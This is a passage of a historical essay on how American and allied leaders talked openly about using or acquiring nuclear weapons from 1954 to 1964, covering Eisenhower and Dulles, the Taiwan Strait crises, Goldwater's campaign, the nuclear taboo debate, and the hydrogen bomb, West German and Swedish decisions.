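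Smith tried again the next day, the day of Eisenhower's remark. Dulles had suggested to reporters that efficient tactical weapons might make it unnecessary to bomb cities. Smith told him that the planned air strikes on the Soviet Union, if successful, would destroy most major Russian cities and cause tens of millions of casualties. Dulles asked Robert Bowie, his head of policy planning, whether that was right. Bowie confirmed it and reminded him that several members of his party had heard a special briefing on the plans at Omaha in January. Smith's note, the National Security Archive's *Discussion with the Secretary* (1955), shows that Dulles had told the public something his own staff knew to be wrong. The note doesn't establish that he was lying, and as they left he was still citing a magazine article on how to immobilize Russia without destroying its cities.

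Senator Hubert Humphrey, a Minnesota Democrat, attacked the administration on 1 April. Humphrey (1955), in *An About Face from War to Peace*, objected mainly to the effect in Asia. He argued that dropping a single American atomic weapon on China would do more to turn Asians against the United States than all the propaganda the Communists could produce. He also doubted that the threats would work, because a government that placed little value on human life and wanted to portray Americans as warmongers had little reason to be frightened. Eisenhower had expressly included small wars when he spoke of using atomic weapons, but Humphrey misread him as now limiting them to major wars and accused the administration of wavering.

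Senator Mansfield's speech later in April made points that Gerard Smith had made in private. According to *Use of Atom Weapons*, Mansfield doubted that even tactical weapons were accurate enough to spare civilians. He charged that the government either lacked the facts about fallout or was keeping them secret. Neither speech forced a retreat, but Mansfield's technical objection was correct.

Allied governments were uneasy, but it is hard to tell how much of their unease was about nuclear weapons. According to Humphrey, Canada had announced that it would stay out of any fighting over the offshore islands. Britain backed out of an agreed plan to take the crisis to the United Nations, and on 28 March Dulles was looking for a replacement, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, March 28, 1955* (1955). Both governments had good reason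 to avoid a war over a few small islands, whatever weapons the Americans used.

British politics shows opinion on nuclear use itself more clearly. On the day of Eisenhower's remark, Labour members of Parliament voted by 141 to 112 to expel Aneurin Bevan from the parliamentary party. Two weeks earlier he had led a revolt by 57 members after demanding that Britain promise never to use the hydrogen bomb except in reply to one. Attlee, the party's leader, had refused. A rule against first use, at least for the largest bombs, therefore already had substantial support in the closest ally of the United States.

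### The turn to talks

On 16 April, a month after the remark, Dulles met Eisenhower in Georgia for two hours and then told reporters that Beijing was still building up its air power opposite Formosa, on a scale "more intensive and more broad" than before, according to Papers Past's *Air Threat to Formosa*. The plans Dulles had described to the Council in March called for atomic strikes on airfields there.

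On 23 April, at a conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to negotiate with the United States. Dulles said he was willing to explore a cease-fire. Three Republican senators wanted an explanation, and Dulles met them at his house on the evening of 27 April.

He told them that the Chinese would gain control of the air over Quemoy and Matsu unless somebody interfered, short of an all-out American atomic attack. Eisenhower did not want to let the Nationalists bomb the airfields during construction, since that would look like preventive war. He was also reluctant to make "a wholesale use of atomic weapons" on the crowded mainland. The bombs would have to burst at ground level, the fallout might cause heavy casualties, and the killing might alienate Asian opinion and ruin Chiang's hope that the mainland would welcome him back.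 So the United States would have to try diplomacy as well as force, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Washington, April 27, 1955* (1955).

Dulles now gave fallout from ground bursts as one reason for not using the weapons, though he had dismissed the point when Gerard Smith raised it six weeks earlier. The record is Dulles's own, and he was speaking to hard-liners, so he may have found it convenient to attribute the reluctance to the president. But it fits Eisenhower's earlier behavior, since he had also retreated in December 1953 when the question moved from principle to particular targets in China. It was also consistent, in a sense, with Eisenhower's public remark to reporters that the great question arose where nobody could confine the damage to military targets, because the airfields turned out to be such a place.

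The crisis eased without a formal settlement. The shelling died down, Quemoy and Matsu stayed in Nationalist hands, and American and Chinese ambassadors began talks at Geneva in August. The State Department's *The Taiwan Strait crisis* documents these events up to the arrangements for the talks.

Whether the nuclear threats helped is uncertain. Beijing did offer talks some five weeks after the "bullet" remark, and a government without atomic weapons had reason to take the remark seriously. But the air build-up continued after it. Dulles told the senators that friendly Asian governments had worked hard at Bandung and had led Zhou to take a peaceful course, though he had a motive to credit Asian goodwill because he was trying to persuade the senators that it justified negotiating. American threats may also have contributed to China's decision to build a bomb, a lasting effect that nobody in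 Washington wanted. Mao Zedong and his colleagues made that decision in January 1955, two months before Eisenhower's remark, so the remark cannot have caused it, but he and Dulles had been hinting at nuclear strikes on China since 1953.

### Why they said it

The Associated Press took the statements of 15 and 16 March as a message to "an uneasy world and the Chinese Communists". Such messages fit NSC 162/2, which recommended warning Moscow and Beijing wherever this might add to deterrence. Eisenhower's deliberate vagueness on 23 March is also consistent with wanting to keep an enemy guessing. On 10 March, however, Dulles did not seem to expect words to deter anyone. He predicted that the Chinese would go on probing until the United States decided to "shoot off a gun", and said that it might have to prove its position by deeds. He raised atomic weapons as a problem of American and world opinion.

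Another possibility is that Dulles and Eisenhower were telling the truth about American war plans. Radford's comments, NSC 162/2 and Alsop's column support this. But the remark was an incomplete description of the plans. Curtis LeMay, the general in charge of the long-range bombers, had prepared an atomic offensive against China. Early in 1954 the air staff asked him to limit its first phase to targets that directly supported Communist aggression, and he refused. Jones finds that concern for sparing Chinese cities played little part in the plan. It was also not settled that the president would give the order, as Bedell Smith had told Eisenhower in 1953 and as Eisenhower told Harsch.

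Tannenwald's view that a main purpose was to wear down public revulsion has the strongest documentary support. Eisenhower and Dulles agreed on that aim in March 1953. Dulles repeated it to the Council two years later, five days before his press conference, and said the president had asked him to start. Eisenhower's remark also reads as an answer to a moral objection, since he volunteered the limit to military targets. He may have improvised the phrase, since he was replying to a reporter, but Dulles had been making the same argument for two years.

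The campaign was closely connected to the war plans because the administration had staked its defense budget on weapons it feared the public would not let it use. It had to change either the budget or public opinion. Dulles admitted as much on 16 March when, after Gerard Smith corrected him about the Russian cities, he said the country would find it very difficult to maintain both conventional and atomic forces. Smith thought this was the real reason for what Dulles had told the press the day before.

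## How open talk of nuclear use became costly, 1954–1964

Fallout had been frightening people for a year when Gerard Smith tried to explain it to Dulles in March 1955. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

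Eisenhower told reporters on 31 March 1954 that there had been "some slight interest" in the tests. He gave the last part of the session to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had gone to the Pacific to watch them (transcript, *The President's News Conference*).

Fallout changed the argument about nuclear weapons because it could harm people who lived nowhere near a target. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, warned in a radio appeal that more radioactivity from bombs would be "a catastrophe for the human race". Tannenwald thinks one of the antinuclear movement's main achievements was to make people see the bomb as something like a chemical or biological weapon rather than mainly an explosive. American officials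 had feared that comparison since 1945, and it undermined Eisenhower's comparison of nuclear weapons to bullets.

Most of the protest was about nuclear testing. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy in the United States both called for a test ban, and from 1957 some protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into test zones. But Canon John Collins, a leader of the British campaign, told a meeting of 5,000 people in February 1958 that whether to have nuclear arms at all was perhaps the supreme moral issue of the day. Western governments kept peace groups under surveillance, tried to derail scientists' meetings and spread propaganda in favor of nuclear weapons, some of which they knew to be false.

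American polls began to show majorities for a policy of no first use in the mid-1950s, well before most leaders considered one. In June 1955, three months after Eisenhower's "bullet" remark, a national intelligence estimate reported growing public pressure on governments to make sure that nuclear weapons "will not be used in war". Yet the remark did not hurt Eisenhower in the next election. In November 1956 he carried 41 of the 48 states against Adlai Stevenson, who had called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. Many Americans evidently favored a rule against first use but did not care enough about it to change their vote.

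### Casual in public, doubtful in private

On 23 January 1957 Charles von Fremd of CBS News, whose question had drawn out the "bullet" remark, asked Eisenhower whether he would also use small atomic weapons in the Middle East, where Eisenhower was asking Congress for authority to use force. Eisenhower said he didn't recall the context of his earlier statement. He supposed he had said that the smaller weapons were "an almost routine part of our equipment nowadays", and that "you would almost have to use them", given how American forces in the area were organized. He would not guess what he would do in the Middle East (transcript of *The President's News Conference*, 23 January 1957).

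Time described him as calm, even casual, and said that budgets and official hints had long made the policy obvious. He still presented the weapons as routine, but he was less forthright than in 1955, when he defended the same view a week after first stating it.

In the National Security Council, Dulles was already arguing for delay. On 27 May 1957 the Council debated a Defense Department draft under which the armed forces would consider nuclear weapons "as conventional weapons from a military point of view" and be ready to use them in local wars. Dulles said he accepted more fully than any of his State Department colleagues that nuclear weapons would eventually be treated as conventional, but he objected that the time had not come. As far as he knew, the United States had no nuclear weapon that was really limited, since its "little bang weapons" were of the type that had destroyed Hiroshima.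 Strauss interrupted to say that weapons 5 to 10 percent the size of the Nagasaki bomb were on the way, though they were still few and expensive. Dulles replied that the allies certainly did not know this.

Dulles then described other people's moral objections as facts that policy had to allow for. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, believed for deep religious reasons that using such a weapon was wrong. All the assistant secretaries of state had strongly opposed the draft because of its likely effect on opinion in their regions. Dulles said that world opinion was not ready, and that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local conflict, the world would see the country as a ruthless military power, as it had once seen Germany. Even so, he called the Defense Department's policy "the wave of the future".

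Admiral Radford replied that the government had adopted the essentials of this policy in 1953 and was already basing its plans on it. The Council then softened the draft. It dropped a sentence claiming that nuclear use in a limited war was unlikely by itself to cause a general war, and it replaced a statement that the allies "must accept" nuclear weapons with a promise to keep persuading them. But it kept the phrase about conventional weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 325th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Dulles's concession therefore changed Washington's message to its allies much more than it affected military planning.

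Eisenhower also confined the passage on local aggression to conflicts in "less developed areas of the world", because he thought fighting in Berlin, and probably in the Near East, could not stay local. American planning for limited nuclear war therefore applied mainly to poor countries, whose officials had complained in 1950 that Americans would use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans.

Two days after the meeting, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced that it was making progress on weapons with much less widespread fallout. That October, Dulles wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the use of nuclear weapons "need not involve vast destruction and widespread harm to humanity", because recent tests pointed to the possibility of confining their effects to chosen targets. In March 1955 he had told the public that American forces already had such weapons. Now he called them a possibility,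 which was closer to the truth. Earlier he had simply insisted that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. Now he was promising nuclear weapons mild enough to use, and so accepting that the existing ones did too much harm.

Moscow had reason to resist the idea of mild nuclear weapons, since small ones might let the United States use its nuclear advantage without starting a general war. According to the CIA's *Soviet Propaganda on Tactical Atomic Weapons and Limited War* (1957), Soviet commentators called the idea of small nuclear wars "a big lie" meant to block an agreement banning all nuclear weapons. A writer in *Izvestia* said American generals had invented it after realizing how dangerous massive retaliation was to their own country. This was propaganda, but Eisenhower's critics at home also said that massive retaliation endangered the United States.

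In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the course they had been following. According to a record in the National Security Archive, Neil McElroy, secretary of defense since October 1957, asked Dulles whether nuclear weapons would prove unusable in war, as chemical weapons had. Dulles wanted urgent work on a more credible strategy. That August, advisers who favored testing brought Eisenhower enthusiastic reports of new thermonuclear weapons. He answered that the weapons were powerful, but that world opinion had more power to push the United States into particular policies.

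Eisenhower and Dulles still did not share the public's revulsion, and Tannenwald calls their change of course an instrumental adaptation. This makes their testimony more useful, because neither man wanted to exaggerate a constraint he disliked.

### The Taiwan Strait in 1958 and the test ban

The constraint soon affected the crisis over Quemoy, which Beijing began shelling again on 23 August 1958. American commanders expected to need atomic strikes on Chinese airfields if the attack grew serious, but Eisenhower insisted that the first response be conventional. Early in September Dulles raised with the Joint Chiefs the worry he had voiced in March 1955. He said that if allied opposition would keep the United States from using nuclear weapons except in Europe or in reply to a Soviet attack, perhaps it was wrong to rely on them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, blamed Communists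 for the opposition in Japan. He said that if the attack continued, the United States would have to use nuclear weapons or lose the islands and then Taiwan.

Eisenhower never faced that choice. American warships escorted Nationalist supply convoys toward Quemoy, and Beijing eased the shelling in October. Public opinion was one restraint, and another was a September warning from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union.

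That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Tannenwald points out that no government had agreed to stop testing a weapon before, and thinks the ban strengthened the idea that nuclear weapons were different from other weapons. But the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons, and it allowed tests underground, which released far less fallout. Governments had met the protesters' most popular demand while giving up little militarily. Plans for nuclear use were harder to change. In July 1959 State Department officials tried to remove the assumption that the weapons were conventional "from a military point of view", and the argument was still unresolved when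 Eisenhower left office in January 1961.

### Goldwater and Johnson

In October 1963 Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator from Arizona who was about to run for president, suggested at a press conference in Hartford, Connecticut, that NATO "field commanders" should have more discretion to use tactical nuclear weapons. He later said reporters had misquoted him and that he meant only NATO's supreme commander. According to Time's *The Fear & the Facts*, Nelson Rockefeller, his rival in the New Hampshire primary, asked how there could be sanity when Goldwater wanted to give area commanders such authority.

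On 24 May 1964 a television interviewer asked Goldwater how he would attack supply trails hidden under the jungle in Vietnam. He said there had been several suggestions, but "I don't think we would use any of them." He then said that low-yield atomic weapons could well strip the leaves from the forest, according to Realtime1960s' *Goldwater floats atomic weapons use in Southeast Asia*. He had described an option and rejected it in the same answer, as Truman had come close to doing in 1950. Two days later he denied favoring nuclear weapons in Vietnam. He said he would never use one "when a conventional weapon would do" and would leave the decision to the commanders, according to The Press' *Goldwater Denial* (1964). Leaving it to the commanders can't have reassured anyone who was worried by what he had said in Hartford.

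In August Goldwater told a convention of war veterans in Cleveland about "these small, conventional nuclear weapons", which he said were no more powerful than the firepower they had faced in battle. This was wrong. Time reported that the smallest such weapon in service, the Davy Crockett, had a minimum force of 40 tons of TNT and could annihilate a dug-in infantry battalion. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, said the words "small" and "conventional" were "dangerously misleading" when applied to any nuclear weapon.

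President Lyndon Johnson answered Goldwater in Detroit on 7 September, without naming him. In *Remarks in Cadillac Square, Detroit* (Johnson, 1964), he said, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." Dulles and Nixon, as well as Goldwater, had said the opposite, and those two had done so from high office in the 1950s. Johnson added that no nation had used the atom against another for 19 years, and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Nine days later, he told an audience in Seattle that every American president had reached the same conclusion about nuclear war, and quoted Truman and Eisenhower in support. Both had condemned nuclear war, but Johnson left out that Truman had also called the bomb "one of our weapons" and that Eisenhower had compared it to a bullet.

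On the evening of the Detroit speech, Johnson's campaign broadcast a television advertisement in which a small girl counts the petals of a daisy, a man's voice takes over with a countdown, and a nuclear explosion fills the screen. It did not name Goldwater either. In July Johnson's press secretary, George Reedy, had told him that people thought Goldwater "pretty reckless", according to Campaigns & Elections' *Daisy Petals and Mushroom Clouds*. On 9 September Johnson told his labor secretary, Willard Wirtz, in a taped call that if Democrats just talked about two-headed babies, sterile men and contaminated milk, voters would "know who they ought to be scared of without our ever saying so" (*LBJ & Willard Wirtz, 9 Sept. 1964*). Ten years after Castle Bravo, Johnson was using the public's disgust at contamination from fallout more than any principle about killing civilians.

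Much of the dispute was about who could order the use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson had all authorized NATO's commander to use them in certain emergencies, such as a breakdown in communications, but Johnson let voters believe that the decision had always been the president's alone. Since 1954 NATO had also based its plans on using atomic weapons from the start of a war, even against a conventional attack. Time reported these facts that September, with little effect on the campaign. Goldwater was proposing something fairly close to existing practice, and proposing it publicly hurt him. By Eisenhower's account, Churchill had warned against such public talk in 1953.

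Goldwater won six states that November and less than 39 percent of the vote. This was probably the first clear electoral penalty for open talk of nuclear use by a major American presidential candidate. Nobody can say how many votes he lost over it, because he had also voted against the Civil Rights Act and was running during an economic boom against a president who had taken office less than a year earlier, after Kennedy's assassination. The penalty did not come at once. The Republicans nominated him in July even though Rockefeller and Governor William Scranton of Pennsylvania had both attacked him over the bomb. The best evidence of the penalty is that Johnson's advisers thought the issue valuable enough to plan around, and Goldwater thought it dangerous enough to retract, deny and explain. According to Time's *The Kickoff*, he used part of his opening campaign speech to promise that he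 did "not intend to be a wartime President".

### Whether a taboo explains it

Tannenwald explains the change by a taboo that had largely prevailed by the early 1960s. The simplest rival explanation is deterrence. By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, so people had good reason to fear a leader who talked lightly of nuclear weapons. Even Johnson's Detroit speech supports the deterrence explanation. He drew an absolute distinction between nuclear and other weapons, but defended it by warning of "blows and counterblows" and a first exchange that would kill 100 million Americans. Vance likewise thought that the step from the largest conventional weapon to the smallest nuclear one led toward all-out war.

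Deterrence explains the early years less well. The officials who complained about the taboo in 1953 had much less to fear from Soviet retaliation, and they were thinking of Korea and China, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Vietnam is an even better test, because American leaders were losing a war there and had many suitable targets, yet barely considered using the bomb. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* reports that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, said fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply counted for "very little, if at all". Bundy was speaking years later, however, and may have been more comfortable remembering scruples than fear.

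The political scientist T. V. Paul proposes a "tradition" of non-use, which is weaker than a taboo. On this view, leaders treat nuclear weapons differently out of habit and because breaking the habit would have serious consequences, such as damage to their reputation. They can make an exception to a tradition in an emergency, while a strict taboo would keep them from considering the option at all. American leaders between 1954 and 1964 never stopped considering nuclear use, so "tradition" describes their behavior better, though "taboo" better describes the public reaction they feared, which was often to the weapon itself, whatever its size.

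Some people may oppose using nuclear weapons only because it would make it easier for other countries to do the same. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tried to separate this worry from moral aversion with a survey experiment. They gave Americans a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and asked whether the United States should destroy it with a nuclear or a conventional strike. Both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians, but the odds of success varied between groups. When the two strikes were equally likely to work, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Those who opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public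 had only a weak aversion to nuclear use.

Sagan and Valentino later posed a harsher choice in a 2017 experiment modeled on Truman's dilemma in 1945. In the scenario, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. About 60 percent of Americans said they would approve of the strike even if it killed two million civilians. Yet Americans have become more critical of the bombing of Japan. The share who supported dropping both bombs or wished Truman had used many more fell from about 76 percent in 1945 to about 31 percent in 2015, according to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks. People may find it easier to condemn a past bombing than to oppose a new one when their own country's soldiers are at risk.

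Later studies have produced mixed results. When Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with questions about international law and ethics, they found that norms against targeting civilians constrained opinion. UMass Amherst describes a separate survey in which 83 percent of respondents said that a nuclear strike on a civilian area should never be legal. Schwartz (2024), who doubts that the taboo is real, found 37 to 54 percent support for nuclear use in experiments in the United States and India. But no target in those experiments had nuclear weapons, so the results show little about cases where the enemy could strike back.

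*Too Brutal for War* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a taboo on the weapon itself. The researchers showed Americans pairs of hypothetical strikes that varied at random in the type of weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Civilian deaths influenced people's choices most, and effectiveness also mattered, but the type of weapon made a difference even when both were equal. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* (Smetana and Onderco, 2025) found that Russian opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries remained stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite a few years of repeated threats from Moscow. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports a series of experiments that began in 2019 with versions of the Iran scenario, concludes that people have no single approach to nuclear use, and that much depends on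 context and personality.

These experiments are evidence against a strict taboo, but weaker evidence about the politics of the 1950s. A respondent reads one briefing from trusted officials and answers alone. In 1957 Dulles had to expect senators, bishops, Soviet diplomats and allied cabinets to attack his case, and in 1964 Goldwater's opponent could pay for advertising against him. Open talk of nuclear use can therefore hurt a politician even if many voters would approve of a particular strike. The effect seems to depend on what leaders expect the public to think. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025), from Peace Research Center Prague, reports an experiment in which British members of parliament and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public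 supported it.

Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, criticize the experimental literature for treating norms as fixed rules that are either strong or weak. They prefer to study contestation, the continuing argument over what a norm means and which of several norms applies. This approach fits the 1950s well, when Dulles appealed to the rule against harming civilians by promising precise weapons, while his critics appealed to the horror of the bomb itself. But almost any outcome is consistent with an argument having taken place, so the approach explains past events more easily than it predicts future ones.

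Whether people object mainly to civilian deaths or to the weapon itself matters for the future of low-yield weapons. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and may land within five meters of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older warheads, but might kill as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons. They warn that fire and radiation could make the real toll much higher. If the public objects mainly to civilian deaths, such weapons could make first use acceptable, which Dulles told the Council in 1957 would happen one day. The lower death toll will matter much less if people object to the weapon itself.

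## Open talk of building the bomb: the hydrogen bomb, West Germany, Sweden and France

Eisenhower, Dulles and, in 1964, Goldwater talked about weapons that American forces already had. In the same years, governments also spoke openly of acquiring nuclear weapons they did not yet have, much as AI companies now speak of superintelligence. The United States publicly set out to build the hydrogen bomb and succeeded, and France celebrated its first atomic test. Sweden debated building a national bomb for more than a decade, then gave up the idea. West Germany asked for nuclear weapons and received launchers for American warheads, which it could not fire on its own.

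### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials began to argue about whether to respond by building a far larger weapon, which they called the "Super". Nobody yet had a working design for it. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Designers could make the explosion bigger by adding deuterium, so only the capacity of the plane or ship carrying the bomb would limit its power.

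The Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but no member endorsed a high-priority program. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a superbomb "should never be produced". They argued that a single bomb was meant to devastate a vast area, so using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. They also thought the United States didn't need it, because it could respond to a Soviet superbomb about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

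The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to tell the world that it was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" to start developing it, and to invite other nations to pledge not to build one. They argued that the United States would probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. Fermi and Rabi used the strongest moral language, but they made American restraint depend on a Soviet pledge, while the other six wanted an unconditional commitment.

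The eight men had in effect proposed a norm against building a weapon before anyone had built it, but the norm was narrow. In the same report they asked for more effort to make atomic weapons available "for tactical purposes", the weapons that Eisenhower later compared to a bullet.

The five commissioners split three to two against developing the Super, according to Lilienthal's memorandum to Truman in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* (1949). Gordon Dean, in the minority, argued that renouncing the weapon would give Moscow a potential monopoly. He and Lewis Strauss favored first approaching the Soviet government in secret and, if that failed and the military agreed, building the bomb and saying so publicly. Henry Smyth, in the majority, replied that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. All five thought public discussion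 was both inescapable and desirable. They doubted that an all-out program could succeed without scientists' support, or that scientists would support it unless their leaders agreed with the policy.

The argument stayed mostly secret until January 1950, when the New York Times ran a long article on the weapon and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee came out in favor of it, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. On 31 January Truman announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, including the hydrogen bomb. He said this work, like all other work on atomic weapons, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). He justified it by his duty to defend the country and did not mention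 the moral objection, which few people outside the government knew about.

The advisory committee had asked Truman to declassify enough for the public to understand how much destruction the weapon would cause. Instead, in a letter to Lilienthal on the same day as his public statement, he ordered that no further official information be released without his approval (Truman, 1950, *President's Secretary's Files*). The letter described the task as finding out whether the weapon was technically feasible, a more modest aim than the one in the public statement. In July, two weeks after the Korean War began, he asked Congress for $260 million for plants to carry out the directive, according to the Truman Library.

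Truman had the power to do what he announced, and the announcement caused him little trouble. No prime minister crossed the Atlantic in response, as Attlee did ten months later after Truman spoke of using the bomb. None of the advisers had refused to work on the weapon, and Fermi spent part of the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos doing calculations for it. The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952.

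Oppenheimer, who had objected to the hydrogen bomb, suffered more than the president did. At his security hearing in 1954, the government's lawyer confronted him with the sentence about never producing a superbomb. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that it opposed the program itself, not only a crash effort. He lost his clearance, though the commission's final decision rested on his character and associations, not on this advice. The physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct, but by then both superpowers had thousands of thermonuclear weapons.

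### West Germany, April 1957

West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons, but not their possession, in the 1954 agreements that brought it into the Western alliance. In early April 1957, just after Britain announced a defense policy built around nuclear missiles, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were nothing more than a further development of artillery. He said the German army naturally could not do without the newest types.

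Adenauer was using the argument of Eisenhower's conventionalization campaign for a different purpose, to make acquiring the weapons sound normal. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, a study of the episode, finds that Adenauer had often made the same comparison in private, and that minutes of his party's executive from earlier years show he understood how destructive the blast and fallout of small weapons would be. He seems to have thought the comparison would reassure people.

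On 12 April eighteen scientists, among them Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, published a reply known as the Göttingen declaration. They wrote that each tactical weapon had an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb, and that "tactical" meant only that armies would also use it against troops. One hydrogen bomb, they wrote, could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable. They admitted that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace, but thought a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by giving up all nuclear weapons. They also said that none of them would take part in producing, testing or using such weapons, according to the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*.

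The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been planning a public statement since 1956, but some of his colleagues hesitated until they read Adenauer's remark. Weizsäcker later admitted that he had smiled a little at the thought that he would now get his declaration.

Franz Josef Strauss, the defense minister, accused the scientists of helping communism. But even conservative newspapers praised them, and Adenauer faced an election in September, so he invited five of them to his office. Two generals briefed them on the military situation, and then Adenauer's press chief presented a joint statement he had already drafted. The scientists won some changes, but the final text omitted their view that Germany should renounce nuclear weapons and implied that the two sides had hardly disagreed. The press chief promised that the army would receive no nuclear weapons for eighteen to twenty-four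 months, but no decision was due in that period anyway.

On 29 April the foreign minister said the government did not intend to equip its forces with atomic weapons, according to Papers Past's *Western Germany's Retort To Russia*, but in private its policy did not change. Adenauer went to Washington soon after the declaration to press the West German claim. Dulles reported that May that Adenauer had a religious objection to using such weapons. The objection may have been sincere, since a leader can want a weapon and believe that firing it would be wrong. In December Adenauer assured Dulles that the West German parliament would approve nuclear storage sites on German soil, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Chancellor Adenauer* (1957).

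The remark embarrassed Adenauer for some weeks and worried him for longer. On 11 May he told his party's executive that 67 percent of people in an unpublished poll had opposed the government's position. Hans-Peter Schwarz (1989), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, takes the poll to be about arming the German forces, but in the minutes that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung published, the question is whether to stop atomic tests. His party still won an absolute majority in September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to give the army the most modern weapons. By 1963 German units had launchers for the short-range weapons he had compared to artillery, while the Americans kept control of the warheads.

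Lorenz concludes that the declaration influenced government policy for a few months at most. West Germany did not get its own bomb because its allies would not allow it. Charles de Gaulle broke off secret talks among West Germany, France and Italy about producing nuclear weapons together after he returned to power in France in 1958, and Washington opposed an independent German bomb. Nobody had asked the eighteen scientists to build one, so their refusal was never tested. Their refusal also protected peaceful nuclear energy, which they urged the government to promote by every means and which Heisenberg had called simply a further development of the chemical industry. One signatory, Otto Haxel, had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives, but the declaration left this out.

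The refusal turned a technical matter of army equipment into a public quarrel. The opposition Social Democrats took up its main demands in parliament, but they accepted the shared American weapons when they joined the government in 1966.

### Sweden's open debate

Sweden belonged to no alliance, and its armed forces asked for a study of atomic weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. Only a small circle discussed the idea until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report calling for nuclear weapons, mainly for use against an invasion. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, counts nearly 3,000 newspaper and magazine articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

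Swedlund presented the bomb as a sensible purchase and gave military reasons for it, but the decision belonged to parliament, and the governing Social Democrats were split. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had studied physics and at first favored the bomb. At a party board meeting in February 1956 he proposed postponing the decision, arguing that Sweden did not yet know enough and should not complicate disarmament talks. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, walked out in protest, as did a female cabinet minister.

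The delay suited both supporters and opponents of a Swedish bomb. In 1958 parliament paid for research on protecting the country against nuclear attack, and Swedish defense scientists used this research as cover for studying weapons design. They planned for 100 tactical weapons. Thorsson organized meetings against the bomb, and churches and labor unions joined in. Twenty-one writers, academics and church leaders started a campaign that barred communists from speaking, so that nobody could dismiss it as Soviet propaganda. Support for the bomb fell from 40 percent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent.

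Military and economic considerations also weighed against a Swedish bomb. The army and navy feared that the air force would take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft. The United States, which by 1960 firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, sold Sweden missile technology and offered it cheap enriched uranium on condition that it was not used for weapons. The offer made the Swedish type of reactor, which was better suited to producing bomb material, too expensive to run. Swedish commanders also came to believe that the United States would protect them. A secret American paper of 1960 stated that the United States would be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, but there is no evidence that anyone told the Swedes.

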